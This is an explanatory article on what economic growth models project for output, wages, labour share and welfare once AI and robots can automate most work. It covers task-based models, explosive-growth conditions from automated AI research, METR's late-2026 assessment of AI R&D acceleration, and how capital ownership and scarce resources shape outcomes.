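# What growth models project for living standards, leisure and health after AGI, and how the results depend on who owns capital

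## How growth models turn AI capability into income, leisure and health

A growth model is a set of equations that describes how an economy's output changes as its workforce, machines and technology change. Economists built such models to explain the steady growth of industrial countries such as the United States, where output per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. More recently, some economists have applied the same equations to artificial intelligence to ask what would happen to living standards if machines could do most or all of the work that people now do. Living standards here means how much people consume, how much free time they have, and how long and how healthily they live.

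Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform every cognitive task a human can. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, use a skilled human as the standard. An AGI could draft a contract or plan a drug trial, but it could not fit a pipe. Under full automation, as Jones (2026) describes it in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, AI performs the cognitive tasks and AI with advanced robots performs the physical ones. An economy with AGI but no capable robots still needs people for physical work, and in many models that completely changes the outcome.

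### Output and who gets paid for it

Growth models start with a production function, which gives an economy's output for any quantities of inputs. The simplest is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, L is labour and K is capital (machines, buildings, software and, in many models of AI, the stock of computing power). Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output.

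If firms compete, the same function determines what workers and owners of capital earn. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more unit of it. A firm that pays workers less than this loses them to a rival, and a firm that pays more gains by cutting jobs, so the wage settles at the marginal product. Likewise, the rental price of capital settles at capital's marginal product. With constant returns, the two sets of payments add up exactly to output. The labour share is the fraction paid for work, about 60 percent in the United States, and the capital share is the rest. The labour share has been roughly stable for much of industrial history, and much of the debate about AI is over whether that would last.

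What happens to the shares when machines multiply depends on the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers. Below one, the two inputs are gross complements; above one, they are gross substitutes. Most models use a production function that holds the elasticity constant, for example:

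Y = (0.4 × K^ρ + 0.6 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ).

Suppose an economy starts with 100 units of capital and 100 of labour. Output is then 100 and the labour share is 60 percent, whatever the elasticity. Now let capital grow tenfold while the workforce stays the same.

| Elasticity | Output | Labour share | Total labour income | Earnings per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
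| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 156 | 94% | 146 | 0.01 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 348 | 32% | 112 | 0.24 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 460 | 13% | 60 | 0.40 |

With complements, there are too few workers for the machines, so firms bid up wages, and output can never exceed 167 however many machines there are. Workers do best in the row where the economy grows least. But the economy is unlikely to reach that row, because the earnings of a unit of capital fall from 0.40 to 0.01, as the last column shows, and investors would stop building machines long before then. With perfect substitutes, the earnings of a unit of capital never fall, so investors can keep building.

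Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour help show which row describes a real economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that studies almost always find a value below one. A survey of many estimates puts the mean at 0.3, and recent work finds values between 0.4 and 0.7. The paper also reports that the share of US business income going to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent since 2000, even though computing power grew enormously, which is what one would expect of a complement.

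However, these estimates all describe machines that could not do most cognitive work. Trammell and Korinek's central question is whether AI will move the economy from the complements row towards the bottom of the table. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) is more sceptical. It calls the elasticity empirically contested and raises an old objection that "capital" includes things too different for one stable number to describe.

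### A smaller share of a larger total

The table also illustrates an identity that holds in every model:

labour income = labour share × output.

When the elasticity is 2, labour's share drops by almost half, but labour's income nearly doubles because output more than triples. Labour income rises as long as output grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. If the share halves, for example, labour income rises only if output more than doubles.

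*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity throughout its model of the US economy up to 2030. In the middle scenario, output in 2030 is 8.3 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while the average wage is only 1.9 percent higher. Workers are slightly better off on average, but labour's share is lower. So neither a falling labour share nor rising output shows on its own whether workers are getting richer or poorer. The average wage is also a poor guide to how a worker fares when their occupation has just lost half its tasks.

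### The task-based model

AI takes over some activities but not others, and a model with a single K and a single L is too coarse to describe this. Most recent work therefore uses a task-based model, in which output combines many tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones trace the idea to a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira. In its simplest form, one unit of labour produces one unit of any task. Once a task is automated, one unit of capital can do it instead.

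Later versions let people and machines differ in how good they are at each task, and firms give the task to whichever is cheaper. Suppose a paralegal earns $40 an hour and reviews two contracts an hour, so each review costs $20. If an AI system can do an equally good review, the firm will use it at $5 a contract but not at $30. In general, capital does a task when its productivity at the task divided by its rental price exceeds labour's productivity divided by the wage.

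Whether machines take over a task depends on their price as well as their capability. In a simple case where people and machines are equally productive, Trammell and Korinek show that capital takes over every task open to it only if there is more capital per automatable task than labour per remaining task. If AGI arrived quickly, the number of automatable tasks could grow much faster than anyone could build data centres, and people would go on doing some work that machines could already do.

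The results also depend on how tasks combine. Most of these models set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, so tasks that are hard to do without and slow to improve become weak links that limit total output. In Jones and Tonetti's extreme case, an economy that could perform every task but one in infinite quantity would have output equal to the quantity of that one task. Jones gives the example of computers, which invert matrices very quickly, though a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

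This elasticity differs from the one in the table above. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) distinguishes the elasticity between tasks from the elasticity between capital and labour within a task. Within an automatable task, capital and labour are perfect substitutes, since either can do the whole job. The economy-wide elasticity between capital and labour is higher than the one between tasks, because firms can also respond to cheap machines by automating more. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the published estimates as an upper limit for the task elasticity, which they set at 0.3. Korinek and colleagues choose 0.5 and note that some estimates exceed one.

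AI pushes the labour share in two directions. When a machine takes over a task, the whole wage bill for that task moves to capital, even if the cost saving is tiny, and the labour share falls. But when machines get better at tasks they already do, those tasks become cheaper, and with an elasticity below one people spend less on them. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the cost of one small task raises the quantity used by about 41 percent and cuts spending on it by about 29 percent. The money goes to other tasks, including those that people still do, so the labour share recovers somewhat. This second effect lasts only while people still do some of the tasks. Once machines can do every task, capital and labour are substitutes in the economy as a whole, and wages are no longer protected by tasks that only people can do.

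Most of these models assume rather than predict how fast these changes happen. Korinek and colleagues assume paths for the range of tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much it saves, without attaching probabilities to them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* also sets its schedule of automation from outside the model, and notes that the largest real-world uncertainty is therefore "an input, not a result". Jones and Tonetti make automation respond to research inside their model, but they still have to choose which past pattern of progress it should continue.

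### Returns and rents

The capital share is everything that does not go to workers, and it mixes together incomes that behave very differently.

One part is the competitive return on things that people can build more of. Korinek and colleagues put the rental price of capital without AI at 11.5 percent of its value a year. Wear and tear takes 5 points, leaving the owner 6.5 percent. If AI makes machines more profitable, investors build more of them and the return falls back. The speed of that fall depends on the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when its return rises by 1 percent. In their middle scenario, the elasticity is 3 and the average wage in 2030 is 1.9 percent above the no-AI path. If capital could expand without limit at the old return, the wage gain would be about 5.5 percent. The difference goes to the owners of machines that are temporarily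 scarce.

Some resources, such as land, stay scarce because nobody can make more of them, and the income from owning them is called a scarcity rent. Trammell and Korinek show that if production requires a fixed resource, and machines substitute for it poorly, its owners' share of income eventually approaches 100 percent as machines multiply. They doubt that this is close, since natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income today and that share is not rising appreciably.

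The remaining part is rent from market power, the profit a firm makes when it can charge more than its costs because no rival can match it. A company with the only AI system good enough for some job would earn this rent. Korinek and colleagues assume perfect competition, as do Jones and Tonetti. That assumption sets the rent to zero, so their capital shares leave out whatever a dominant AI company might earn. The omission may also matter for interpreting the past. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's caution that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and mark-ups over cost, not from productive machines.

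The distinction between competitive returns and rents affects who gains. Anyone with savings can earn the competitive return by buying a broad range of assets, but a rent goes only to those who hold the scarce resource or bought into it before its price rose.

### From output to welfare

Even a perfect forecast of output would not show how well people will live. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, compare France with the United States in 2005. French output per person was 67 percent of the American figure, and consumption was only 60 percent. But the French lived about three years longer, worked 535 hours a year per person compared with 877, and shared consumption more equally. Accounting for all of these differences, Jones and Klenow put French welfare at 92 percent of the American level. They also note that a high investment rate raises output but reduces current consumption. This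 tradeoff matters for any economy that invests much of its income in data centres.

To put such different things on one scale, economists use a utility function, which assigns a number to how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption. The usual choice has diminishing marginal utility: each extra dollar adds less than the one before. How much less depends on a parameter, gamma (γ). When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1 and to a quarter if γ is 2. The formula is

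u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ equals 1.

Economists call this form constant relative risk aversion. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with not being alive, which has a utility of zero.

When γ is above 1, utility can't exceed ū. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) sets ū so that a year of life at today's average US consumption is worth about six years of that consumption. With γ at 2 and today's consumption counted as 1, utility is 7 − 1/c. That gives 6 today, 6.9 if consumption rises tenfold, and never more than 7. With γ at 1, utility has no ceiling but rises slowly, from 6 to 8.3 for a tenfold rise in consumption. Much of the disagreement about how good an AI boom could be is due to different assumptions about γ, which no experiment has tested at consumption levels close to these.

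Diminishing utility is also why ownership matters so much. If ten people each consume 1 and total output rises tenfold to 100, an equal split gives everyone 10. If one person instead owns all the machines and the others' incomes stay the same, nine people still consume 1 and the owner consumes 91. With γ at 2, average utility in the unequal case rises from 6 to about 6.1, the same as if everyone's consumption had risen by 11 percent. With γ at 1, the unequal case is equivalent to a 57 percent rise for everyone. The equal split raises everyone's consumption by 900 percent in both cases.

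Those percentages are measures of consumption-equivalent welfare: the change in yearly consumption that would be worth as much to a person as the change being valued. Jones and Klenow define it by imagining someone who is about to live a whole life as a random member of a society, without knowing whether it will be a rich life or a poor one, long or short. They then ask by what factor one would have to multiply consumption in the United States to make this person indifferent between living there and living in the other country. In their simplest version, with γ at 1, the value of a life is

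life expectancy × (ū + log of average consumption + value of leisure − half the variance of log consumption).

The last term is the penalty for inequality. Life expectancy multiplies everything else, so an extra year of life is worth more when life is better. The ceiling on utility limits the gains from extra consumption but not from extra years of life.

The measure has gaps, and some matter more for studying AI than for comparing France with America. Jones and Klenow use life expectancy to stand in for health, which they call very imperfect, so a drug that relieved chronic pain without lengthening life would not register. They also leave out political freedom and public safety. Because their formula treats all time outside paid work as leisure, an hour counts the same whether a person chose a shorter week or lost a job.

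## What theory says about output growth when machines can do the work

In today's economy, building more machines can't keep output per person growing for long, because people have to run them. Once there are more machines than workers can use, another one adds little. Long-run growth has come from technology that makes each worker more productive. Machines that could do people's work could speed up growth by building more of themselves and by doing the research that improves technology. The main reason to expect a smaller speedup is that some tasks may stay hard to automate and hold back the rest.

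### Machines that build machines

Suppose machines can do any job a worker can. As they multiply, people's contribution to production becomes negligible, and output is roughly

Y = A × K,

where K is the stock of machines and A is what a dollar of machines produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If owners invest a fraction s of output in new machines, and a fraction d of the old ones wears out, the stock changes each year by

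s × A × K − d × K.

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of the stock, and therefore of output:

growth = s × A − d.

K has dropped out, so growth doesn't slow down as machines multiply, and the economy needs no new inventions to keep growing.

The speed of this growth depends on A. In the US figures that Korinek and colleagues use, an additional dollar of capital adds 11.5 cents a year to output and loses 5 cents a year to wear and tear. Total output is about 29 cents a year per dollar of capital (11.5 cents divided by capital's 40 percent share of output), but workers produce much of that.

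| What $1 of machines produces in a year, without workers | Growth if owners invest 25% of output | Growth if owners invest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 cents (today's machines) | −2.1% | 0.8% |
| 29 cents (today's output per dollar of capital) | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| 50 cents | 7.5% | 20% |
| $1 (a machine that pays for its own copy in a year) | 20% | 45% |

At 25 percent investment, machines as productive as today's would wear out faster than they could replace themselves. So even if machines can do all the work, growth takes off only if they are also cheap relative to what they produce. In the last row, the economy doubles about every four years at the lower investment rate.

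Growth accelerates if the machines also get better. If A starts at 50 cents and rises 5 percent a year, and owners invest a quarter of output, growth rises from 7.5 percent to 28 percent in 20 years. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about preferences, any fall in saving as owners get richer would be too slow to stop the acceleration. They also cite evidence that people who live off capital save more than people who live off wages, so automation might raise the saving rate.

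Firms could arrive at this point without a sudden leap in AI. If a robot that can replace one worker costs $600,000, few firms would buy it at today's wages. But as ordinary investment raises wages and lowers the return on other equipment, the robot becomes a better investment. In Trammell and Korinek's version of this model, with capital earning 40 percent of income, firms start building robots once equipment per worker exceeds two-thirds of a robot's price, or $400,000 for this robot. If machines that can do all work are possible at any price, wage growth eventually makes them profitable.

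The stock of machines could grow much faster than living standards. Machines might build other machines unaided while people are still needed to produce consumer goods and services such as meals and childcare. If capital and labour are complements in those industries, consumption can grow only as fast as workers there become more productive. In the borderline case, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly one. If capital's share is 40 percent, a machine stock growing by 20 percent a year then raises consumption by 8 percent a year.

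Land and other natural resources could also slow growth. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which resources earn 5 percent of income and the elasticity of substitution between them and other inputs is one. Growth then no longer accelerates without limit, but if technology improves by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is still 20 percent a year under full automation, compared with 1.5 percent when capital earns a third of income. If resources are harder to replace than in this case, growth eventually depends on using them more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek note, though, that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight brings to the Earth's surface.

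### AI that does research

Economists describe technological progress with an equation for the production of ideas. In the version known as semi-endogenous growth, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, it is

growth rate of T = constant × R^λ / T^β,

where T is the level of technology and R is the number of researchers. Lambda (λ) is usually below one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Beta (β) is above zero because ideas get harder to find as a field advances.

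With a fixed number of researchers, T rises, the fraction gets smaller and growth slows down. To keep growth steady, the number of researchers has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, which gives

growth rate of T = (λ/β) × growth rate of R.

Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of one-third for λ/β from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, the research workforce must grow by 3 percent a year for technology to improve by 1 percent a year.

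If AI replaces the researchers, the amount of research depends on how many computers the economy can afford, which rises with output. If people are still needed for ordinary production, a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent. The extra output pays for 1 percent more research machines, which raises the flow of ideas by λ percent, but ideas also become β percent harder to find. Each improvement therefore makes the next one come sooner if λ is larger than β, while the feedback dies out if λ is smaller.

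With λ/β at one-third, the acceleration in growth dies out. Automating research alone would still raise long-run growth a little. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology would improve by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent.

A large boom could still come before that modest long run. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. The US spends less than 2 percent of GDP on information-processing equipment, so it could expand research a great deal before running short of resources.

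#### When feedback becomes an explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, also called a singularity, output becomes infinite at a definite date. Suppose technology initially grows at 2 percent a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its level. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25, so technology becomes infinite after 50 years. Infinite output is physically impossible, so the relevant possibility, as Trammell and Korinek explain, is that an economy follows such a path until it runs into limits on something like land or energy.

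Explosions are easier to get when machines also do part of ordinary production. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes new machines, and those machines raise output again. If capital's share of income is α, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/(1 − α) percent. With AI doing all the research, the condition for a singularity is therefore

λ/(1 − α) > β, or equivalently α > 1 − λ/β.

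Trammell and Korinek credit the underlying result to Aghion, Jones and Jones. If λ/β is one-third, capital's share has to exceed 67 percent. But they also cite an estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that puts λ/β at three-fifths, which lowers the threshold to 40 percent, about where the US is today. This estimate is higher because it accounts for the average researcher becoming less able as research expanded. AI wouldn't have this problem, since a company can run as many copies of its best model as it has computers for. If machines can do all of production, capital's share (α) is one and the condition holds for any positive λ.

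Much therefore depends on λ/β, which varies widely between fields. For semiconductors it is about 5, assuming the industry hasn't benefited from research done elsewhere. For AI software, Trammell and Korinek infer a value above one, because the computing power needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has taken somewhat longer to double. A value above one means software research could sustain an explosion without any improvement in chips.

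These estimates all come from research done by people, and AI could change them in either direction. Human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas more computing power can go into one larger system, which might waste less effort. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and a shortage of either could slow it down. Trammell and Korinek add that useful data may come largely from people and firms going about their work, in which case millions of virtual researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce it. Some experiments also have to be done in sequence, however many researchers there are.

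Growth can also be limited by how profitable research is. An inventor earns money from an invention until someone else improves on it. If AI makes improvements arrive faster, each invention earns money for less time, so firms have less reason to pay for research. Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which automating part of the research process lowers growth for this reason.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to an economy with several research sectors. Better software can help design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so no single sector has to meet the condition alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress,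 fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as tasks are automated fast enough.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an earlier, non-mathematical account of the same work, gave about a 50 percent chance that better software alone would sustain accelerating progress, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These odds for the three feedback loops are judgements, and nobody has yet tested the full condition properly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves estimating it, for a model with economic feedback, to future research.

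### Weak links

Suppose AI made one kind of work free and unlimited. How much richer would everyone be? The answer is easiest to see when tasks combine in fixed proportions, so that more output requires more of every task. Take an economy of 100 workers in which two write software. When software becomes free, the two programmers move to other work. The economy now has 100 people doing what 98 did before, and output rises by a factor of 100/98. If the free task used to earn a share s of income, the factor is

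1/(1 − s).

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy. Jones concludes that infinite free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer, because the other 98 percent of the work would still have to be done.

This formula is a special case. If people can partly substitute one task for another, the gain is larger, and if the displaced programmers can't do anything else, it is smaller. Writing σ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks (below one), output rises by a factor of

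(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)) if the displaced workers move to other tasks and are equally productive there, and

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) if they produce nothing afterwards.

The next table uses an elasticity of 0.2, which makes tasks very hard to replace with one another.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | Output multiple, displaced workers idle | 1/(1 − s) | Output multiple, displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
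| 2% | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 18 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 100 | 316 |

The assumption about what displaced workers do hardly matters for software, but it matters a great deal for larger changes. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports Jones's calculation that replacing all cognitive labour, taken as half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. That equals the table's figure if the displaced workers stay idle. If they could all become equally productive electricians and nurses, output would more than double. Few accountants could make that switch quickly, but over a generation many people would train for different jobs, so 19 percent looks low as a long-run estimate.

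In every column, most of the output gain comes when automation is nearly complete. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds far more than going from zero to 50 percent. This is why Jones argues that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

Weak links also help explain why 150 years of automation did not speed up growth. In the task-based model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, growth is constant if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. People move into the tasks that are left, so the economy gets more of each. With an elasticity of 0.5 and plenty of capital, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of 2 percent a year. For growth to accelerate, that fraction has to rise. If firms automated 10 percent a year and investors could build machines fast enough, growth would be 20 percent.

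### How long weak links might last

Jones argues from history that the transition will be slow. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all changed how people lived, yet US growth stayed at about 2 percent a year. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user's productivity has risen far less. Jones considers it possible that each of these inventions only kept growth from falling, and that AI will do the same. He thinks a growth explosion is possible but expects it to take decades, and the simulations he built with Tonetti follow this pattern.

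Critics reply that AI differs from earlier machines because it is general, whereas an electric motor can't learn to do the jobs that electric motors leave behind. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that systems that transfer what they learn between tasks have already broken the historical trend, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show it. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 percent. Almost all of the difference comes from their expectations about robots. The blogger expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, while Jones's examples of work that will take decades to automate include rewiring a renovated building and calming an elderly patient with dementia through the night.

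If the robots arrive by 2030, the elasticity between tasks will matter much less, because energy and materials would limit output instead of human labour. But the evidence that they will arrive by then is mainly rapid progress on cognitive tests and improving dexterity in laboratory robots. We can't infer from either what a reliable robot electrician will cost, and the first table in this section shows how much that cost matters.

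Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a different objection to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas improve all tasks generally. Coey argues that a task holding back the whole economy is also the most profitable one to automate, so companies would direct their research at it. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it can't represent AI improving itself, and it assumes that AI leaves the idea-production equation unchanged, even though AI might make past research easier to find and combine. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. Davidson and colleagues have since built one with separate research sectors, and their six-year result shows how much the change can matter.

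New kinds of work could prolong the need for human workers. Web developers and data scientists did not exist a century ago, and a count of today's tasks that AI can do leaves out tasks that don't exist yet. Trammell and Korinek accept this but argue that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so a machine that matched all of them could do the new tasks as well.

Economic statistics so far support Jones. In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching growth explosion and found that growth was not rising and that information technology was not taking over the capital stock. Trammell and Korinek report that repeating the exercise with data up to 2025 gives the same result. But they caution that these statistics would give little warning of an explosion that started in AI research, because AI research is such a small part of the economy.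 Evidence from inside AI companies is more useful for detecting that kind of explosion.

### Evidence from AI companies in late 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

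The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

Even a reliable doubling would fit both sides of the debate about weak links. Readers of a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, discussed a case in which coding takes half of researchers' time and the other half is a strict bottleneck. If coding then took no time, researchers' output would at most double, as the 1/(1 − s) formula gives for s = 1/2. A doubling could be a single step that ends when coding takes almost no time, or an early stage of the feedback that Davidson and colleagues describe. The two could be distinguished by whether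 the pace keeps rising as AI takes over the remaining research tasks, such as choosing which experiments to run.

Google DeepMind was more cautious in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. One would expect this if writing code was not the main constraint. By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

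The six-year simulation starts from full automation of software research, which neither company had reached. At Google, about 88 percent of code changes in October still needed a person to steer or contribute. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) puts the chance at 60 percent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement.

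## What theory says about wages and labour's share after full automation

Average wages have risen over the last two centuries even though machines have taken over a great deal of human work. Economists have a general explanation that applies to almost any new technology, as long as production still needs people. Under full automation it no longer does, and wages could rise, level off or fall, depending on how cheap the machines are, how quickly investors build them and whether some other resource runs short.

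### Why new technology usually raises wages

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which owners of capital receive 40 and workers 60. A new technology then raises output to 110 with the same machines and workers. At first, owners may collect much of the extra 10. But their higher return attracts investment in new machines, whose owners compete for the same workers and bid up wages until the return falls to its old level. The original machines then earn 40 again, and workers earn at least 70, a rise of 17 percent.

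Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, prove a general version of this. If R is the rental price of capital, then

total wages = F(K, L) − R × K.

Firms add machines until one more machine produces exactly R, so a small change in K doesn't change the right-hand side. If R stays constant, workers receive all the extra output the technology produces from existing inputs.

The result is the same whether inventors meant the technology to help workers or to replace them. *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) reaches a similar result with a task-based model. Automation lowers the wages of the workers it displaces, but once capital has adjusted, the productivity gain outweighs the displacement. Labour's share can still fall, because the owners of the added machines receive income too.

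The proof assumes constant returns to scale, competitive markets, a constant interest rate, and machines that don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. It covers only the average wage. Caselli and Manning accept that most workers could lose while a minority gains a lot, although everyone gains in the long run if people can move freely between occupations.

The condition on interest rates no longer holds under full automation. In the example, if the rental price rose by a quarter, owners would receive 50 instead of 40 and workers would get none of the gain. Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason for interest rates to rise, but they were comparing economies that had stopped growing. When machines build machines, growth and the return on capital can both stay high. Caselli and Manning also note that their result would not hold if robots were identical to people, because labour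 would no longer be scarce.

### What changes when machines can do every task

Normally, workers gain from investment because firms need people to run the new machines. Once machines can do every job, a firm that is short of workers can buy robots instead of raising wages to attract them.

Wages don't have to fall, though. Trammell's 2025 post *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes a model in which people and robots both need ordinary equipment. In the earlier example, firms start building the $600,000 robot once equipment per worker reaches $400,000. From then on, investors add robots and equipment in step, so every worker, human or robot, has $400,000 of equipment. Wages stop rising but don't fall, just as if the population had grown and investors had equipped all the newcomers.

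If engineers then cut the robot's price to $60,000, firms build robots until there is only $40,000 of equipment per worker, and wages fall by 60 percent. The effect on wages therefore depends on how much a robot costs compared with the equipment that makes a worker productive.

Trammell uses this kind of model to argue that people could still earn a decent wage even if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. With constant returns to scale, that kilowatt-hour produces as much as the person does, so the power company can charge a lot for it. The common worry that nobody will pay people a decent wage is justified if extra robots make each worker less productive, for example because land is scarce.

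### Automation against investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the transition itself. They order tasks by complexity, which they interpret as the computing power a machine needs to do the task. Adding up a spreadsheet column needs very little, while walking on two legs over rough ground needs a lot. At any date, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that limit rises exponentially. Tasks are gross complements, and one unit of capital does as much as one worker at an automated task.

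If the capital stock stays fixed, wages first rise as automation spreads and then fall. Early on, automation puts plentiful capital to better use, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later, displaced workers crowd into the few tasks left, so an extra hour of work there is worth less. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital per worker and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent. Beyond that point, there are too many workers for the remaining tasks, so some go back to tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

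Investment has the opposite effect, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. The next table covers the case where tasks have no maximum complexity and firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining ones each year. It applies Korinek and Suh's formulas with their main parameter values, which allow the capital stock to grow by at most 18 percent a year in the long run.

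| Remaining tasks automated each year | Output growth | Wage growth | Long-run labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| 20% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

In Korinek and Suh's model, investment keeps pace with automation at rates of up to 9 percent a year, and faster automation raises wage growth. Above 9 percent, investors can't build machines fast enough, so wage growth slows, and it stops when automation reaches 18 percent a year. The paper gives a long-run labour share of 100 percent for rates between 9 and 18 percent, but this looks like a mistake, because wages grow more slowly than output in its formulas.

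If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as one might expect because the brain has finite computing power, machines eventually reach it. No tasks are then left that only workers can do, and wages cannot stay above what a unit of capital earns, however much people save.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, each starting with a labour share of 66 percent.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
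| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise at about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, with a long tail of harder ones | Collapse early, start growing again around year 9 |

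The figures of 5 and 20 years come from a 2023 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In both AGI scenarios, growth eventually settles at 18 percent a year. The parameters imply a wage of about 1.4 at the start and 0.5 after the collapse, a loss of nearly two-thirds.

This estimate of the loss is unreliable because it assumes that a worker does exactly as much as one unit of capital, and nobody knows how many dollars of machinery will replace a worker. Trammell argues that economic principles give no guidance on where wages would settle, and reports that Korinek agreed the calculation had no particular justification.

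Wages also need not stay low. Automation is the only technological progress in the four scenarios. When Korinek and Suh let AI do research as well, both workers and machines become more productive. Wages then rise faster and faster until output reaches a singularity shortly after year 10, though labour's share still declines.

Governments could also slow automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, limits on automation that start to bind in year 14 keep wages growing exponentially. The limits reduce output only slightly at first, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have without them.

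### Land and other scarce resources

The outlook for wages is worse when Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that earns 10 percent of income. As machines multiply, each has less of the resource to work with, so the return on machines falls until investors only replace those that wear out. Automation continues, and even if it is slow, it eventually outpaces investment. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25.

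That simulation again has no technological progress besides automation, though modest progress could offset severe scarcity. Suppose natural resources earn 5 percent of income and the elasticity of substitution between them and other inputs is one. If the number of workers (human and robot) and the amount of equipment both increase a thousandfold, wages fall by 29 percent. A 41 percent improvement in technology would offset that. After a millionfold increase, wages would be half their original level. If resources were harder to replace, wages would fall faster.

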